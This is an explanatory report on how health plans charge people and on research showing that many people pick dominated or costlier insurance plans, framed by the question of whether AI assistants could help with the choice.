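# Can AI assistants help people choose health insurance without steering them badly?

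## How health plans charge people, and when one plan is plainly worse than another

Once a year, most Americans with private health insurance pick a plan from a menu or stay in the one they have. People in the Netherlands, Switzerland and a few other countries do something similar under tighter rules. Plans on the same menu can differ by thousands of dollars a year in cost for the same person, and economists have found that many people pay more than they need to. Government websites, counsellors and brokers have long offered help with the choice. AI assistants, which are conversational systems built on large language models, now offer it too, which raises the question of whether their advice corrects people's mistakes or adds to them, and whose interests it serves. To judge any of this advice, we need a way to tell when one plan is better than another, and that starts with how plans charge.

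### What a plan costs

The premium is the fixed price of a plan, which people pay whether or not they use any care. Employers usually cover most of it for their workers, so someone comparing plans at work needs to count only their own share of the premium. In KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), a yearly survey by a nonprofit health research organisation, the average premium for a single worker is $9,804, of which the worker pays $1,672.

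The deductible is the amount a person pays for care each year before the plan starts to share the cost. Coinsurance is the share of each bill the person pays after that, and the out-of-pocket maximum is the most a person can pay for covered care in a year, premiums excluded. *Your total costs for health care*, a page on the federal insurance website HealthCare.gov, follows an invented customer called Jane, whose plan has a $1,500 deductible, 20% coinsurance and a $5,000 maximum. In February Jane sees a doctor and pays the whole $125. By May Jane has met the deductible, and the same visit costs $25. By October Jane has paid $5,000 in total, so the visit is free for the rest of the year. (Jane's bills have reached $19,000 by then: $1,500 plus 20% of the remaining $17,500 comes to $5,000.)

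Many plans also charge copayments, which are flat amounts such as $27 for a primary care visit, the average in the KFF survey. Copayments make plans harder to compare. In *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2020) simplify the comparison by replacing a plan's separate charges with a single coinsurance rate, chosen so that the insurer still pays the same share of an average population's bills. For example, one plan in their data had 20% coinsurance on most services, a $20 copayment for primary care visits and 25% coinsurance on most drugs, which they converted to a flat 21% coinsurance rate. This method works better for people with a typical mix of care than for someone whose bills are nearly all for one expensive drug.

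Which bills a plan covers also depends on its formulary and its network. The formulary lists the drugs the plan covers and what each costs the member. The network is the set of doctors and hospitals the plan covers on its normal terms. Some plans, usually called HMOs, pay nothing for non-emergency care outside the network, while PPOs pay for it but charge the patient more. The out-of-pocket maximum generally limits only what the patient spends inside the network.

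Total yearly cost puts the money together. Let x be the year's medical bills, P the premium, D the deductible, c the coinsurance rate, M the out-of-pocket maximum and H anything the employer pays into a health account. Then:

C(x) = P − H + min{ M, min(x, D) + c × max(x − D, 0) }

A worker's total cost is the premium minus the employer's contribution (H), plus all bills up to the deductible and the worker's share of bills above it, until out-of-pocket spending reaches the plan's maximum. On a graph of total cost against medical bills, the line rises dollar for dollar up to the deductible, then more slowly, and is flat after the maximum. Subtracting all of H makes sense for a health savings account (HSA), because that money belongs to the worker. Some employers instead fund a health reimbursement arrangement, which only pays medical bills, so a worker who stays healthy gains nothing from it.

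Jane's $5,000 out-of-pocket maximum already includes her $1,500 deductible, but a reader could easily count the deductible twice. HealthCare.gov's glossary entry, *Total cost estimate (for health coverage)*, describes total cost as "premium + deductible + out-of-pocket costs + any copayments/coinsurance". Someone who took this literally would add the deductible to the maximum and get $6,500.

### Plan A and Plan B

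Suppose a menu has two plans with the same network, the same formulary and no employer contribution to an account. Plan A has a $1,200 premium, a $2,000 deductible, 20% coinsurance and a $4,000 out-of-pocket maximum. A is fairly ordinary, since the average deductible in the KFF survey is $1,955 and the average coinsurance for a doctor's visit is 20%. Plan B has a $3,000 premium, a $500 deductible, 20% coinsurance and a $3,000 out-of-pocket maximum. B looks safer because its deductible and maximum are lower. The table shows the total yearly cost of each plan and of a version of B with a $2,000 premium.

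| Medical bills in the year | Plan A | Plan B, $3,000 premium | Plan B, $2,000 premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,200 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| $500 | $1,700 | $3,500 | $2,500 |
| $1,500 | $2,700 | $3,700 | $2,700 |
| $2,000 | $3,200 | $3,800 | $2,800 |
| $5,000 | $3,800 | $4,400 | $3,400 |
| $12,000 | $5,200 | $5,800 | $4,800 |
| $13,000 or more | $5,200 | $6,000 | $5,000 |

With B at $3,000, A is cheaper in every row, so B's better coverage never makes up for its higher premium. Choosing A saves $1,800 for a person with no medical bills, $600 for someone with bills between $2,000 and $12,000, and $800 for someone who is very sick.

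This is because B's extra premium, $1,800, is larger than the most A could add in out-of-pocket spending. A's deductible is $1,500 higher, but B's members pay 20% coinsurance on that $1,500 anyway, so A can add at most 80% of it, or $1,200. People find this hard to see from a benefits brochure partly because neither the gap between the deductibles ($1,500) nor the gap between the out-of-pocket maximums ($1,000) equals that $1,200.

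If B's premium is cut to $2,000, the better plan now depends on a person's medical bills. B costs only $800 more in premiums and can save up to $1,200 in out-of-pocket costs. A is cheaper when bills are below $1,500, and the plans cost the same at exactly $1,500. Above that, B is cheaper, by $400 over most of the range and by $200 at the top. A healthy person might reasonably take A, and a person expecting surgery should take B. B can save someone money only if its premium is below $2,400.

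### Strict dominance, and a weaker kind

One plan strictly dominates another when its total yearly cost is lower at every level of medical bills. If the more expensive plan is also no better in any other respect, it is a dominated plan. Strict dominance is a useful test of advice because it can be applied without knowing anything about the person. An adviser who recommends B at $3,000 has made a mistake no matter who is asking, as long as the plans' networks and other features are the same.

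For many pairs of plans, the comparison is less clear. If B's premium were $2,300, A would still be cheaper for people with no bills or very large ones, but it would cost up to $100 more for bills between $1,875 and $12,500. Liu and Sydnor call this pattern ambiguous and compare such plans using second-order stochastic dominance, which accounts for how likely each level of bills is. Plan A dominates Plan B if everyone who dislikes risk and prefers to pay less would choose A given those chances. Equivalently, for any dollar threshold, the average amount by which A's cost exceeds the threshold is no greater than it is for B.

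Suppose a person's medical bills next year will be $0, $5,000 or $20,000. Plan A would then cost them $1,200, $3,800 or $5,200 in total, and plan B, at a $2,300 premium, would cost $2,300, $3,700 or $5,300. If the $20,000 year is at least as likely as the $5,000 year, A has second-order dominance over B, because the $100 it saves in the $20,000 year offsets the extra $100 it costs in the $5,000 year. If the $20,000 year is less likely, someone who cared only about costs above $3,700 could sensibly prefer B. Second-order dominance therefore depends on a forecast of the person's health, unlike strict dominance.

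Both definitions compare only money, and Liu and Sydnor's results depend on the assumption that an employer's high-deductible plan has at least as good a network as its other plan. They give reasons for this assumption, but their data contain no information on networks. A plan that saves someone $600 but excludes their cancer specialist does not dominate a plan that includes the specialist. Drug coverage causes a deeper problem, because x itself changes from plan to plan. If one formulary covers a $400-a-month drug and another excludes it, the same prescriptions produce different covered bills, so comparing the two plans at the same x no longer compares them for the same care.

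Taxes can also change the comparison. Workers usually pay premiums from income before tax, while out-of-pocket spending may come from income after tax. At the 25% tax rate Liu and Sydnor assume, B's extra $1,800 in premiums costs only $1,350 in take-home pay, and A's smallest advantage falls from $600 to $150. Paying A's bills through an HSA increases A's advantage, because that money is also exempt from income tax. But running an HSA is a hassle. Liu and Sydnor use estimates from earlier work that put the cost of this hassle at about $78 a year for some people and $1,110 for others. The larger figure would more than offset A's $600 advantage, though it is debatable whether hassle that people imagine before trying the account should count as a real cost.

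The formula also adds up a whole year's costs and ignores when they are due. If a $2,000 bill arrives in January, a member of Plan A pays $2,000 plus a $100 monthly premium, while a member of Plan B, at the original $3,000 annual premium, pays $800 plus $250. By the end of January, the member of Plan A has paid $1,050 more. Plan A's lower premium makes up that difference by the end of August and leaves its member $600 ahead by the end of December. But someone with no savings may have to borrow in January or skip the care, so the "dominated" plan has an advantage for that person.

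### Where people choose

Employer plans cover the most people, almost 157 million under age 65, according to KFF. Most firms that offer insurance offer only one type of plan, but larger firms employ most workers, and 68% of covered workers are at a firm that offers more than one type. The employer decides which plans to offer and how much of each premium to pay.

Some employers do offer plans like B at $3,000. Liu and Sydnor estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates, in one sense or the other, at roughly half of the firms they studied. Their main explanation is that healthier workers tend to choose high-deductible plans, which makes those plans cheaper to run, and employers pass the saving on to whoever picks them. Among firms where the two deductibles differed by around $1,000, the extra coverage in the low-deductible plan was worth about $407 a year to an average worker, but the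 total premium was $952 higher. Some firms also seem to favour high-deductible plans on purpose. In either case, the high-deductible plan dominates only within that menu, and its price would probably rise if everyone moved to it.

The Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplaces serve people who buy their own insurance, many of them with a federal tax credit towards the premium. CMS, the federal agency that runs HealthCare.gov and Medicare, reports in its *Plan Year 2027 Marketplace Plans and Prices Fact Sheet* that marketplace customers can choose from an average of 100 plans from five to six insurers, and that 35 of the plans are HSA-eligible. Enrolment for 2027 runs from November 1, 2026 to January 15, 2027. KFF's *9 Things to Watch for the 2027 ACA Open Enrollment Period* (2026) describes higher premium payments after enhanced tax credits expired.

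Marketplace insurers, unlike employers, must price their plans as if the same average population would join each one. This requirement should make it rarer for one of an insurer's plans to be plainly worse than another, though it does not reduce price gaps between insurers. HealthCare.gov also labels some plans "easy pricing". Those in the same category, from bronze to platinum, share the same deductible, out-of-pocket maximum and other charges. CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026) was meant to end the requirement that insurers sell these standardised plans. A federal judge has since suspended eight of the rule's provisions while a lawsuit proceeds. ACHI's *Federal Judge Blocks Key Provisions of Sweeping Marketplace Rule* reports that one of them would have let bronze plans exceed the standard out-of-pocket cap of $12,000.

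Medicare, the federal programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, involves several choices at once. Members can stay in traditional Medicare, which lets them see a broad range of doctors. It has no out-of-pocket maximum, so their costs keep rising as they use more care. Many buy a separate Medigap policy to cover that risk and a Part D plan for drugs. Or they can join Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers bundle the coverage, cap yearly spending and usually restrict the network. MedPAC's *The complexity of Medicare enrollment decisions for beneficiaries* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, counts an average of 39 Medicare Advantage plans and 11 stand-alone drug plans per person in 2026. KFF's *Medicare Advantage 2026 Spotlight* (2025) gives an average of 32 Medicare Advantage plans, counting only those with drug coverage.

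Premiums are of little use for comparing Medicare Advantage plans. KFF's *Medicare Advantage in 2026* reports that three quarters of people in individual plans with drug coverage pay no premium beyond the standard one for Medicare's outpatient coverage. The plans differ mainly in cost sharing, networks and covered drugs. Some mistakes are also hard to undo. Insurers generally have to accept every Medigap applicant only during a limited early window, so a person who tries Medicare Advantage first may later be unable to get a Medigap policy.

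Dutch residents also choose among private insurers, but the government fixes the basic package, and insurers must accept everyone at the same price for a given policy. Adults face a compulsory deductible and can raise it by up to €500 for a lower premium. Their costs rise with the care they use until they reach the deductible, after which the insurer pays nearly everything. Choosing a deductible therefore means deciding whether the discount is worth the risk of paying up to €500 more. This simplicity makes it easier to study how people handle such a choice in the Netherlands than in the United States.

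### Who gives advice

Official websites can calculate these costs for free. HealthCare.gov estimates each plan's total yearly cost for low, medium or high use of care. The default is medium, according to a CMS consumer guide, so a shopper who doesn't change it sees each plan's cost at only one level of use. With B at $2,000, that shopper could easily miss that A is cheaper for anyone with bills under $1,500. Medicare's Plan Finder lets people check their own drugs, pharmacies and clinicians, but MedPAC finds that it gives little information about Medigap premiums and the extra benefits in Medicare Advantage.

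The federally funded State Health Insurance Assistance Program (SHIP) offers free one-to-one help with Medicare from trained counsellors, many of them volunteers. People who use it tend to like it, but in a 2022 Commonwealth Fund survey that MedPAC cites, only 4% of Medicare Advantage members and 5% of people in traditional Medicare had used it to guide their choice. Counsellors told MedPAC's interviewers that calls were increasing and sessions were getting longer.

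Brokers and agents (the terms are mostly interchangeable) are licensed professionals who help people compare plans and enrol. Insurers pay them, usually by commission. A broker doesn't have to work with every insurer in the area, and so may not mention some plans. Many Medicare members in MedPAC's focus groups were happy with agents who had gone through their medications and preferred doctors with them. *Shopping for an ACA Plan This Year?* (Appleby, 2026) reports that fewer brokers are available, so marketplace shoppers may find it harder to get this help for 2027.

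An AI assistant can take a plain description of someone's health and budget, ask follow-up questions, explain a deductible and recommend a plan. It might be a general chatbot or a tool on the website of an insurer, broker or employer. Some assistants can look up current plans and run a calculator, while others rely on their training data and whatever the user pastes in. The cost formula is simple, so a current model should have little trouble with it once it has the right numbers. Getting the right information is harder, because the assistant needs this year's networks and formularies, a sensible estimate of the person's medical bills, and some idea of whether that person could pay $2,000 in January.

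## What enrolment records show about people's choices

How much an adviser can help depends on how well people choose without one. Economists have studied this with enrolment records, which show the plan each person chose and usually the other plans they were offered. The records are easiest to interpret when an employer offered a dominated plan, because that plan is the wrong choice for everyone.

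### Paying $528 to save $250

Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees at one American firm who could choose from 48 plans. The plans differed only in cost-sharing and price, so nobody had to weigh a better network against a lower premium. Of the 48 plans, 36 had a lower deductible than an otherwise identical plan. For 35 of those 36, the plan with the higher deductible would have cost the employee less in total, however much care they used.

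In one comparison, an employee could pay $528 more in premiums to cut the deductible by $250. Anyone who did so would lose money every year, whatever their medical bills. They would lose the full $528 if they had no bills, and at least $278 if they had large ones, because the lower deductible saves at most $250. With a 20% coinsurance rate, the smallest possible loss rises to $328.

Taxes reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. At a 25% tax rate, the $528 costs $396 in take-home pay, which is still well above $250. The lower deductible could break even only at a tax rate of about 53% or more, and then only if it saved the full $250.

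Even so, 61% of the employees chose a dominated plan, or 55% once Bhargava and colleagues allowed for taxes. The money forgone averaged $372 a year, and in total it came to 24% of the premiums on the chosen plans. Employees with low incomes were more likely to make the mistake, and so were those with chronic illnesses. Most employees did not move to a better plan the next year, though they had by then lived with the cost of the old one. (In online experiments that followed, Bhargava and colleagues traced the problem mainly to a poor understanding of insurance.)

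### How common these menus are

Liu and Sydnor looked for the same pattern beyond one firm, at 331 employers that offered one high-deductible plan and one lower-deductible plan in 2015. After simplifying each plan's charges to a single coinsurance rate, they found that at 37% of the firms the high-deductible plan cost less however much care an employee used. At another 25%, it was cheaper in both the best and the worst year but cost more somewhere in between. Only 32% offered the trade-off that most people would expect, a lower premium in exchange for higher costs in a bad year.

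At the firms with strict dominance, an average employee could expect to save $1,121 a year by taking the high-deductible plan. On average, 47% of employees at those firms were in such a plan, compared with 25% at the firms with a real trade-off. People seem to respond to a good price, but about half still pay for the worse plan. These enrolment figures are less precise than Bhargava and colleagues' because the survey reports enrolment by type of plan, not by individual plan.

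Liu and Sydnor also tested whether such menus come mainly from adverse-selection pricing, in which employers pass on the savings from healthier members, or from deliberate subsidies for the high-deductible plan. Most of their evidence supports the selection explanation. Employers contributed almost the same amount to both plans, differing by only $16 on average, so the typical firm was not favouring either one. Among firms that offered only one type of plan, premiums differed by about as much as coverage did. The premium gap was disproportionately large only where workers could choose between the two types. At the firm that Bhargava and colleagues studied, the gap came from actuaries' forecasts of who would pick each plan.

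Still, subsidies matter at some firms. When Liu and Sydnor recalculated the results as if no employer contributed more to the high-deductible plan than to the lower-deductible one, 45% of the strict-dominance cases disappeared. They also considered whether employers were using the subsidy to move employees out of the lower-deductible plan before closing it. Few firms dropped that plan, and firms with an especially attractive high-deductible plan were no more likely to do so.

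The result also depends heavily on the employer's payment into a health savings account (HSA). Among firms that offered an HSA, the high-deductible plan strictly dominated at 36%, but this falls to 12% if employees ignore the employer's payment. An adviser who left the payment out would therefore miss most of the dominated plans.

In *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance*, Leive, Friedberg and Davis (2024) followed employees of a large public university from 2014 to 2017. The university offered three plans with the same network. In 2015, the most generous plan cost an employee and spouse $2,904 in premiums and had a $500 deductible. The high-deductible plan cost $360 and had a $4,000 deductible, and the university put $1,500 into a health savings account for employees who chose it. A couple in that plan with $4,000 of bills would pay $360 + $4,000 − $1,500 = $2,860, less than the other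 plan's premium alone.

The middle plan, with a $1,092 premium and a $1,000 deductible, was closer in value to the high-deductible plan, so Leive and colleagues relied on the weaker, probability-based kind of dominance. By that standard, the high-deductible plan was better for almost everyone, but most employees chose another plan and paid an average of $1,700 extra a year.

A shortage of cash seems to explain only part of this, though a $4,000 deductible is frightening for someone with no savings. Employees who doubted they could find $2,000 within a month were more than twice as likely to both choose a dominated plan and pass up the university's matching payments for retirement saving. But that association fell by half when Leive and colleagues accounted for how well people understood their benefits and finances. In their simulation, the cost of borrowing at high interest to pay bills early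 in the year could explain 5% to 10% of the dominated choices.

### Marketplace plans that are dominated only for some people

The pricing rules on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces prevent some of these gaps, but the help for people on low incomes makes a different mistake possible. Eligible customers get lower deductibles and copayments only if they buy a silver plan. For those just above the poverty line, the help raises the share of average bills a silver plan pays from about 70% to 94%, compared with about 80% for a gold plan. A customer in this group who buys a gold plan from the same insurer, with the same network and a higher premium, usually pays more for worse coverage.

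People with incomes too high for cost-sharing reductions can make the opposite mistake by choosing a silver plan. The federal government stopped reimbursing insurers for the reductions in 2017, and many insurers recovered the money by raising silver premiums. In some places silver plans then had higher premiums than gold plans, even though they covered less for anyone who didn't get the reductions.

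Bronze plans are harder to judge. If a tax credit covers the whole premium, a healthy person may save money with a bronze plan, so the plan is not dominated, though choosing it could be unwise because silver would protect them much better. An adviser on the marketplace, unlike one at most employers, needs to know the customer's income to tell which plans are dominated.

### Drug plans in Medicare

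Such a clean test is rarely possible in Part D, because the cheapest drug plan depends on a person's prescriptions. Researchers have to work out what each person would have paid in every available plan.

Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, studied the plans chosen by 477,393 people in 2006, the first year of Medicare's drug programme. They built a calculator like the one on Medicare's website to work out what each person would have spent on premiums and prescriptions under every stand-alone drug plan in the area. Only 12.2% of people had chosen the cheapest plan. On average, people could have cut their total spending by 30.9%.

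That figure compares plans by what they would have cost for the drugs people went on to buy, including new ones they could not have known they would need. People's choices looked even worse when Abaluck and Gruber instead used the previous year's drugs, or a prediction based on them.

Some people might also pay extra for steadier costs. To account for this, Abaluck and Gruber matched each person with 200 others who had used similar amounts of medicine the year before, and calculated how much the group's costs varied under each plan. They counted only the alternatives that carried no more risk than the plan the person had chosen. More than 70% of people still had a cheaper option, and the typical saving was 23.3%.

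In *Plan Selection in Medicare Part D*, Heiss, Leive and colleagues (2013) used Medicare claims for about 1.2 million people a year from 2006 to 2008. They mainly compared the expected cost of each person's plan with that of the cheapest plan Medicare's Plan Finder would have shown, which is closer than hindsight to what a shopper could have known. Fewer than 25% of people had a plan that was as good. People overspent by an average of about $300 a year, or 15% of expected spending on drugs and premiums. In an earlier version of the paper, Heiss and colleagues (2012) judged plans in hindsight, and fewer than 10% of people met that standard.

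These results come from the programme's early years. Many plans then had a "donut hole", a range of spending in which the plan paid nothing, and out-of-pocket costs had no firm limit. Congress has since closed the hole and capped what people pay for drugs each year, so the dollar amounts may not apply to today's plans.

Abaluck and Gruber also tried to find out what people were getting wrong. Their model describes how attractive plan j is to person i:

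u(i, j) = β₀ × premium(j) + β₁ × expected drug costs(i, j) + β₂ × variance of those costs(i, j) + other features(j) + ε(i, j)

The last term, ε, covers whatever the other terms leave out. A dollar spent on premiums is worth the same as a dollar spent at the pharmacy, so a careful shopper should weigh the two equally (β₀ = β₁). People gave premiums far more weight than pharmacy costs. They also paid more for features such as donut-hole coverage than those features were worth to them. They gave almost no weight to the variance of their costs, though this result was less stable. Abaluck and Gruber estimated that people would have been 27% better off if they had all chosen rationally.

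They later re-estimated the model with complete Medicare records and got coefficients of −0.794 for each $100 of premium and −0.168 for each $100 of drug costs. An extra $100 in premiums therefore put people off a plan nearly five times as much as an extra $100 in drug costs. The later model probably overstates how much people neglected drug costs, because it used realised costs, which people could only partly foresee. But the original model used predicted costs and gave the same basic pattern.

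### Mistake or preference?

A person might knowingly pay $300 more for an insurer they trust, or for one that handles problems well over the phone. Claims data don't record those reasons. So unless one plan strictly dominates another, a choice that a researcher calls a mistake may reflect something the person values.

Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016), in a comment also titled *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, made this objection. They counted a choice as a clear mistake only if another plan was at least as good on every feature they measured, including cost, risk and quality. By this test, 79% of enrolment decisions from 2006 to 2010 were consistent with basic consumer theory. They also calculated that a typical person needed to value their chosen brand at only $47 for the choice to make sense.

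Abaluck and Gruber (2016), in a reply with the same title, objected that the test could hardly detect a mistake. If one plan would save someone thousands of dollars but has a very slightly lower quality rating, the test still counts the more expensive plan as a reasonable choice. This can matter in practice because more than 5% of people in 2006 could have saved over $1,000 by switching. Abaluck and Gruber also rejected the $47 figure. That amount might justify the chosen plan over one alternative, but the person had dozens, and the choice has to be justified against all of them.

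Their best evidence comes from plans sold under the same brand, because loyalty to an insurer can't explain why someone picks one of its plans over another that is both cheaper and less risky. In 2006, 38% of people who had such a pair available chose the worse plan, compared with the 46% expected if they had chosen at random. The share fell to 23% by 2010, which is still a lot of people given that most brands had only two or three plans.

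Abaluck and Gruber did concede that the share of people buying donut-hole coverage rises with drug spending, as it should. A graph in their 2011 paper, based on incomplete records, had shown a share of about 10% at almost every level of spending, as if nobody considered their own prescriptions. But even in the complete records, only 22% of the people who would have saved money with this coverage had it, and the rest lost $590 on average.

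With the better data, Abaluck and Gruber estimate the average loss at 19.6% of costs, or $272 a person. Researchers disagree about how far the estimated loss falls when the unexplained term ε is counted as a real preference. It falls from 27.8% to 9.2% in one of Ketcham and colleagues' versions of the model, but only from 19.6% to 16.4% in Abaluck and Gruber's version.

Keane, Ketcham and colleagues concluded in *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans* that the average loss is small. An earlier version of their model divides people into three behavioural types, including a "rational" type that works out its expected drug costs, so it doesn't assume that everyone reasons, or fails to reason, in the same way. Separating tastes from errors still requires a statistical model, and the choices alone can't confirm that the model separates them correctly.

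The same-brand results make it unlikely that most of the overspending in Part D reflects careful choice. But it would be wrong to assume that everyone would want to save the full $300. Unlike the researchers, an adviser can show someone the price difference and ask whether the more expensive plan is worth it to them.

The objection is much weaker for the employees Bhargava and colleagues studied, whose plans differed only in money. It still applies somewhat, because people can dislike deductibles for their own sake. In a survey by Leive and colleagues, many university employees kept a dominated plan in a hypothetical choice even after being clearly shown its cost. Employees like these were more willing to pay higher premiums to avoid deciding whether to spend money each time they needed care. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on values, but an adviser should at least make sure people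 know how much more the plan costs.

### Staying put

Someone who keeps the same plan for five years may like it, may find switching tedious, or may never have looked at the alternatives. In *Estimating the Heterogeneous Welfare Effects of Choice Architecture*, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) treat this inertia as a mixture of preferences, information costs, switching costs and psychological biases. Ordinary enrolment records can't easily separate these, because most people chose their own starting plan.

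*The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) studied Medicare Part D members with low incomes. Medicare randomly assigns many of them to a free plan when they turn 65, and they can opt out. Only 16% opted out at the start, and five years later 55% had still never made an active choice.

Brot-Goldberg and colleagues used a pricing rule as another test. When a plan's premium rises above the government's subsidy, Medicare by default moves these members to a different free plan, again at random. The share of members who changed plans jumped from almost none in plans just below the limit to 97% in plans just above it. Some could have kept their old plan for as little as $2 a month. If people stayed out of loyalty, many more would presumably have paid, even on a low income.

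Members whose new plan covered few of their medicines cut their drug consumption by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for members with a better match. Yet members with the worst possible match were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to opt out than those with the best one. This makes it hard to believe that people weigh the hassle of switching against the benefit, because about 92% of members would have to find the hassle worse than losing $1,040.

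Brot-Goldberg and colleagues think most people aren't paying attention when the decision comes up. About a quarter of members made an active choice on some occasions but not others, and the researchers attributed two thirds of the variation in attention to passing circumstances. Inattention could also explain the average switching cost of $2,032 a year that Handel (2013) estimated at one employer, because that method assumes people knew what they were giving up.

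These members pay very little for their plans or their drugs, so people who could save hundreds of dollars may behave differently. Some evidence suggests that other people do learn. Heiss and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Ketcham and co-authors, who found that customers of one insurer overspent much less in Part D's second year, mostly because they switched plans. But the employees in Bhargava and colleagues' study also had money at stake, and most didn't move to a better plan.

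Inertia also gives insurers a reason to start with low prices and raise them later. Abaluck and Gruber suspected that some insurers did this in 2006. When they repeated their calculation with 2007 premiums, the average possible saving fell from 30.9% to 25%, so low opening prices may explain part of the 2006 figure. Even a good recommendation can go out of date within a year, and people who have just taken advice may feel no need to check again.

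### A simpler choice in the Netherlands

Americans may choose badly only because their plans are so complicated. The Dutch choice of deductible is a useful comparison because it is much simpler.

Suppose the discount for adding the full €500 to the deductible is €250. Someone with a 10% chance of paying all of the extra €500 and a 90% chance of paying none of it saves €250 and expects to pay €50 more for care, so they gain €200 on average. Someone who is certain to pay all of it loses €250. The two options break even when the chance is 50%. People who dislike risk might want a larger margin, but the most they can lose is €250.

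*The Social Determinants of Choice Quality* (Handel, Kolstad and colleagues, 2020) used Dutch administrative records to predict each person's health costs and compare a lower deductible with a higher one. Many people passed up a higher deductible that would have benefited them, so a simpler menu evidently doesn't prevent poor choices by itself. People with more education chose markedly better, especially if their degree or job was analytical. Colleagues, neighbours and relatives also influenced people's choices, which widened the gap between groups.

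### Who chooses worst

The findings are most consistent on income and education. Lower-paid employees made worse choices at both the American firm and the university, and less educated people made worse choices at the university and in the Netherlands. Leive and colleagues found that the university employees who both chose a dominated plan and passed up retirement matching were also more likely to be women or non-white. The two mistakes together cost them an average of over $7,000 in retirement savings across four years.

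Lack of effort doesn't appear to explain this. Leive and colleagues offered employees money for answering extra questions about insurance and retirement saving. Employees with lower incomes were more likely to try the questions but less likely to get them right.

When people are compared by health, the group that makes the most mistakes doesn't always lose the most money. In Bhargava and colleagues' study, chronically ill employees were more likely to choose dominated plans, but a sick person loses less from each such choice. In the $528 example, someone with large bills gets up to $250 back, while someone with none gets nothing. In the Netherlands, most people who lose by keeping the standard deductible are healthy, and people with high bills are usually right to keep it.

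Researchers also disagree about whether the same people make bad choices each time. Leive and colleagues found that employees in a dominated health plan were 29% more likely to forgo the retirement match, and the link also held at ten other universities. This suggests that some people are persistently more prone to such mistakes. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found that people's attention mostly comes and goes. Both findings may be right, since the first concerns how well people understand their options and the second whether they get around to choosing. A clear explanation of deductibles could help employees who are confused, but not those who never open the enrolment letter.

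## Experiments on why people choose badly

Enrolment records show which plan people picked but rarely why. The employees who faced 48 plans may have lost track of them, in which case a shorter menu would have helped. They may have understood the prices and still hated the idea of a large deductible, in which case nobody needs to correct them. Or they may not have known how to compare plans, a problem that a calculator or an adviser could solve. Experiments can help tell these explanations apart because researchers can change the menu or the information and hold everything else fixed.

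### Shorter menus and clearer consequences

Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor followed their study of employees with online experiments in which people made hypothetical choices from simplified menus. About 4,000 people took part, according to Bhargava (2015), *Health Insurance and the Affliction of Choice*.

One experiment varied the number and layout of the plans on offer. In the simplest version, people saw four plans that differed only in deductible and premium, so they could spot the dominated ones with a little subtraction. Most people still chose a dominated plan. Complexity made a modest difference, but it can't be the main reason so many employees overpaid.

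Another experiment tested whether people knowingly pay extra to avoid a deductible. It showed some participants the consequences of each plan, including the least and the most they could end up spending. The share choosing a dominated plan was 48% without this information and 18% with it. This suggests that many people who choose dominated plans don't do so knowingly, because someone who had already worked out the consequences and still wanted the low deductible would have no reason to choose differently.

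Bhargava and colleagues also measured people's understanding of insurance in three ways. Among those who scored high on all three, under 2% chose a dominated plan. People who understand insurance probably also read surveys more carefully, so understanding may not explain the whole result. But if an informed dislike of deductibles were common, more of this group should have chosen dominated plans. The 18% who still chose badly may include some people who really do prefer to avoid deductibles, along with others who skimmed or didn't follow the explanation.

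The survey by Leive and colleagues suggests that some people do have such a preference, which can affect choices more when no plan is dominated. *Heterogeneity in health insurance choice* (Hermanns, Kairies-Schwarz and colleagues, 2025) reports a paid laboratory experiment in Germany in which people chose 12 times from menus of six or 12 plans. Everyone knew the exact chance and cost of six possible illnesses. The researchers separately measured each person's attitude to risk using lotteries.

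On average, people chose plans with more coverage and higher premiums than the plan with the best expected value. For some, this was consistent with their choices in the lotteries. Many others chose plans that fitted neither their attitude to risk nor the aim of saving money, which suggests they made mistakes or used rules of thumb.

Bhargava thinks people choose by a rule of thumb, taking the plan that seems to suit someone with their health and tolerance for risk, without comparing the plans' value. For example, a person who is often ill might take the plan with the lowest deductible. That rule works for many sets of plans, but not when the low-deductible plan is dominated.

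### Knowing the words and doing the sum

Understanding insurance can mean knowing the terms or being able to combine the numbers. The Employee Benefit Research Institute's *health plan knowledge is often lacking* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,011 Americans. Most understood premiums and deductibles but not drug copayments or out-of-pocket maximums. People who know the terms can still combine the numbers incorrectly.

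Johnson, Hassin and colleagues (2013), in *Can Consumers Make Affordable Care Affordable?*, ran six online experiments on web pages modelled on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. People had to pass a test on terms such as "deductible" before their answers counted. They then looked for the cheapest plan for a family of three, once from a set of four plans and once from a set of eight. The researchers told them how many times the family would see a doctor and how much other care it would need, so nobody had to forecast anything or weigh a risk. What remained was this sum:

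yearly cost = 12 × monthly premium + visits × copayment + min(other bills, deductible)

Suppose a family will make nine visits and have $900 of other bills in a year, and is choosing between two hypothetical plans. The first has a $300 monthly premium, a $20 copayment and a $500 deductible, so it costs $3,600 + $180 + $500 = $4,280. The second has a $250 premium, a $30 copayment and a $1,500 deductible, so it costs $3,000 + $270 + $900 = $4,170. The second plan is $110 cheaper despite its higher deductible, because the family has only $900 of bills that count towards it.

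In the first experiment, 42% of people found the cheapest of four plans and 21% found the cheapest of eight. Guessing would have produced 25% and 12.5%. Doubling the number of plans halved the success rate, but it also halved the chance of guessing correctly, so this is weak evidence that the longer list itself confused people.

Paying people to choose well didn't help. In one version, a correct answer was worth $1.88 on average. In another, people lost 10 cents for every $100 they overspent, and they took 38% longer but chose no better. MBA students at Columbia, given the same kind of task, found the cheapest plan 73% of the time. Those who said they had used a spreadsheet were right 85% of the time and overspent by only $47 on average. The task was possible, but it seems to have required knowing what to add up and having a reliable way to do it.

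A calculator ought to supply the second of these, but showing people each plan's total yearly cost helped surprisingly little. It made no clear difference in one experiment. In the next, it raised the share of people who chose the plan with the lowest total cost by 10 percentage points, to 47%, and cut the average error by $216, to $364.

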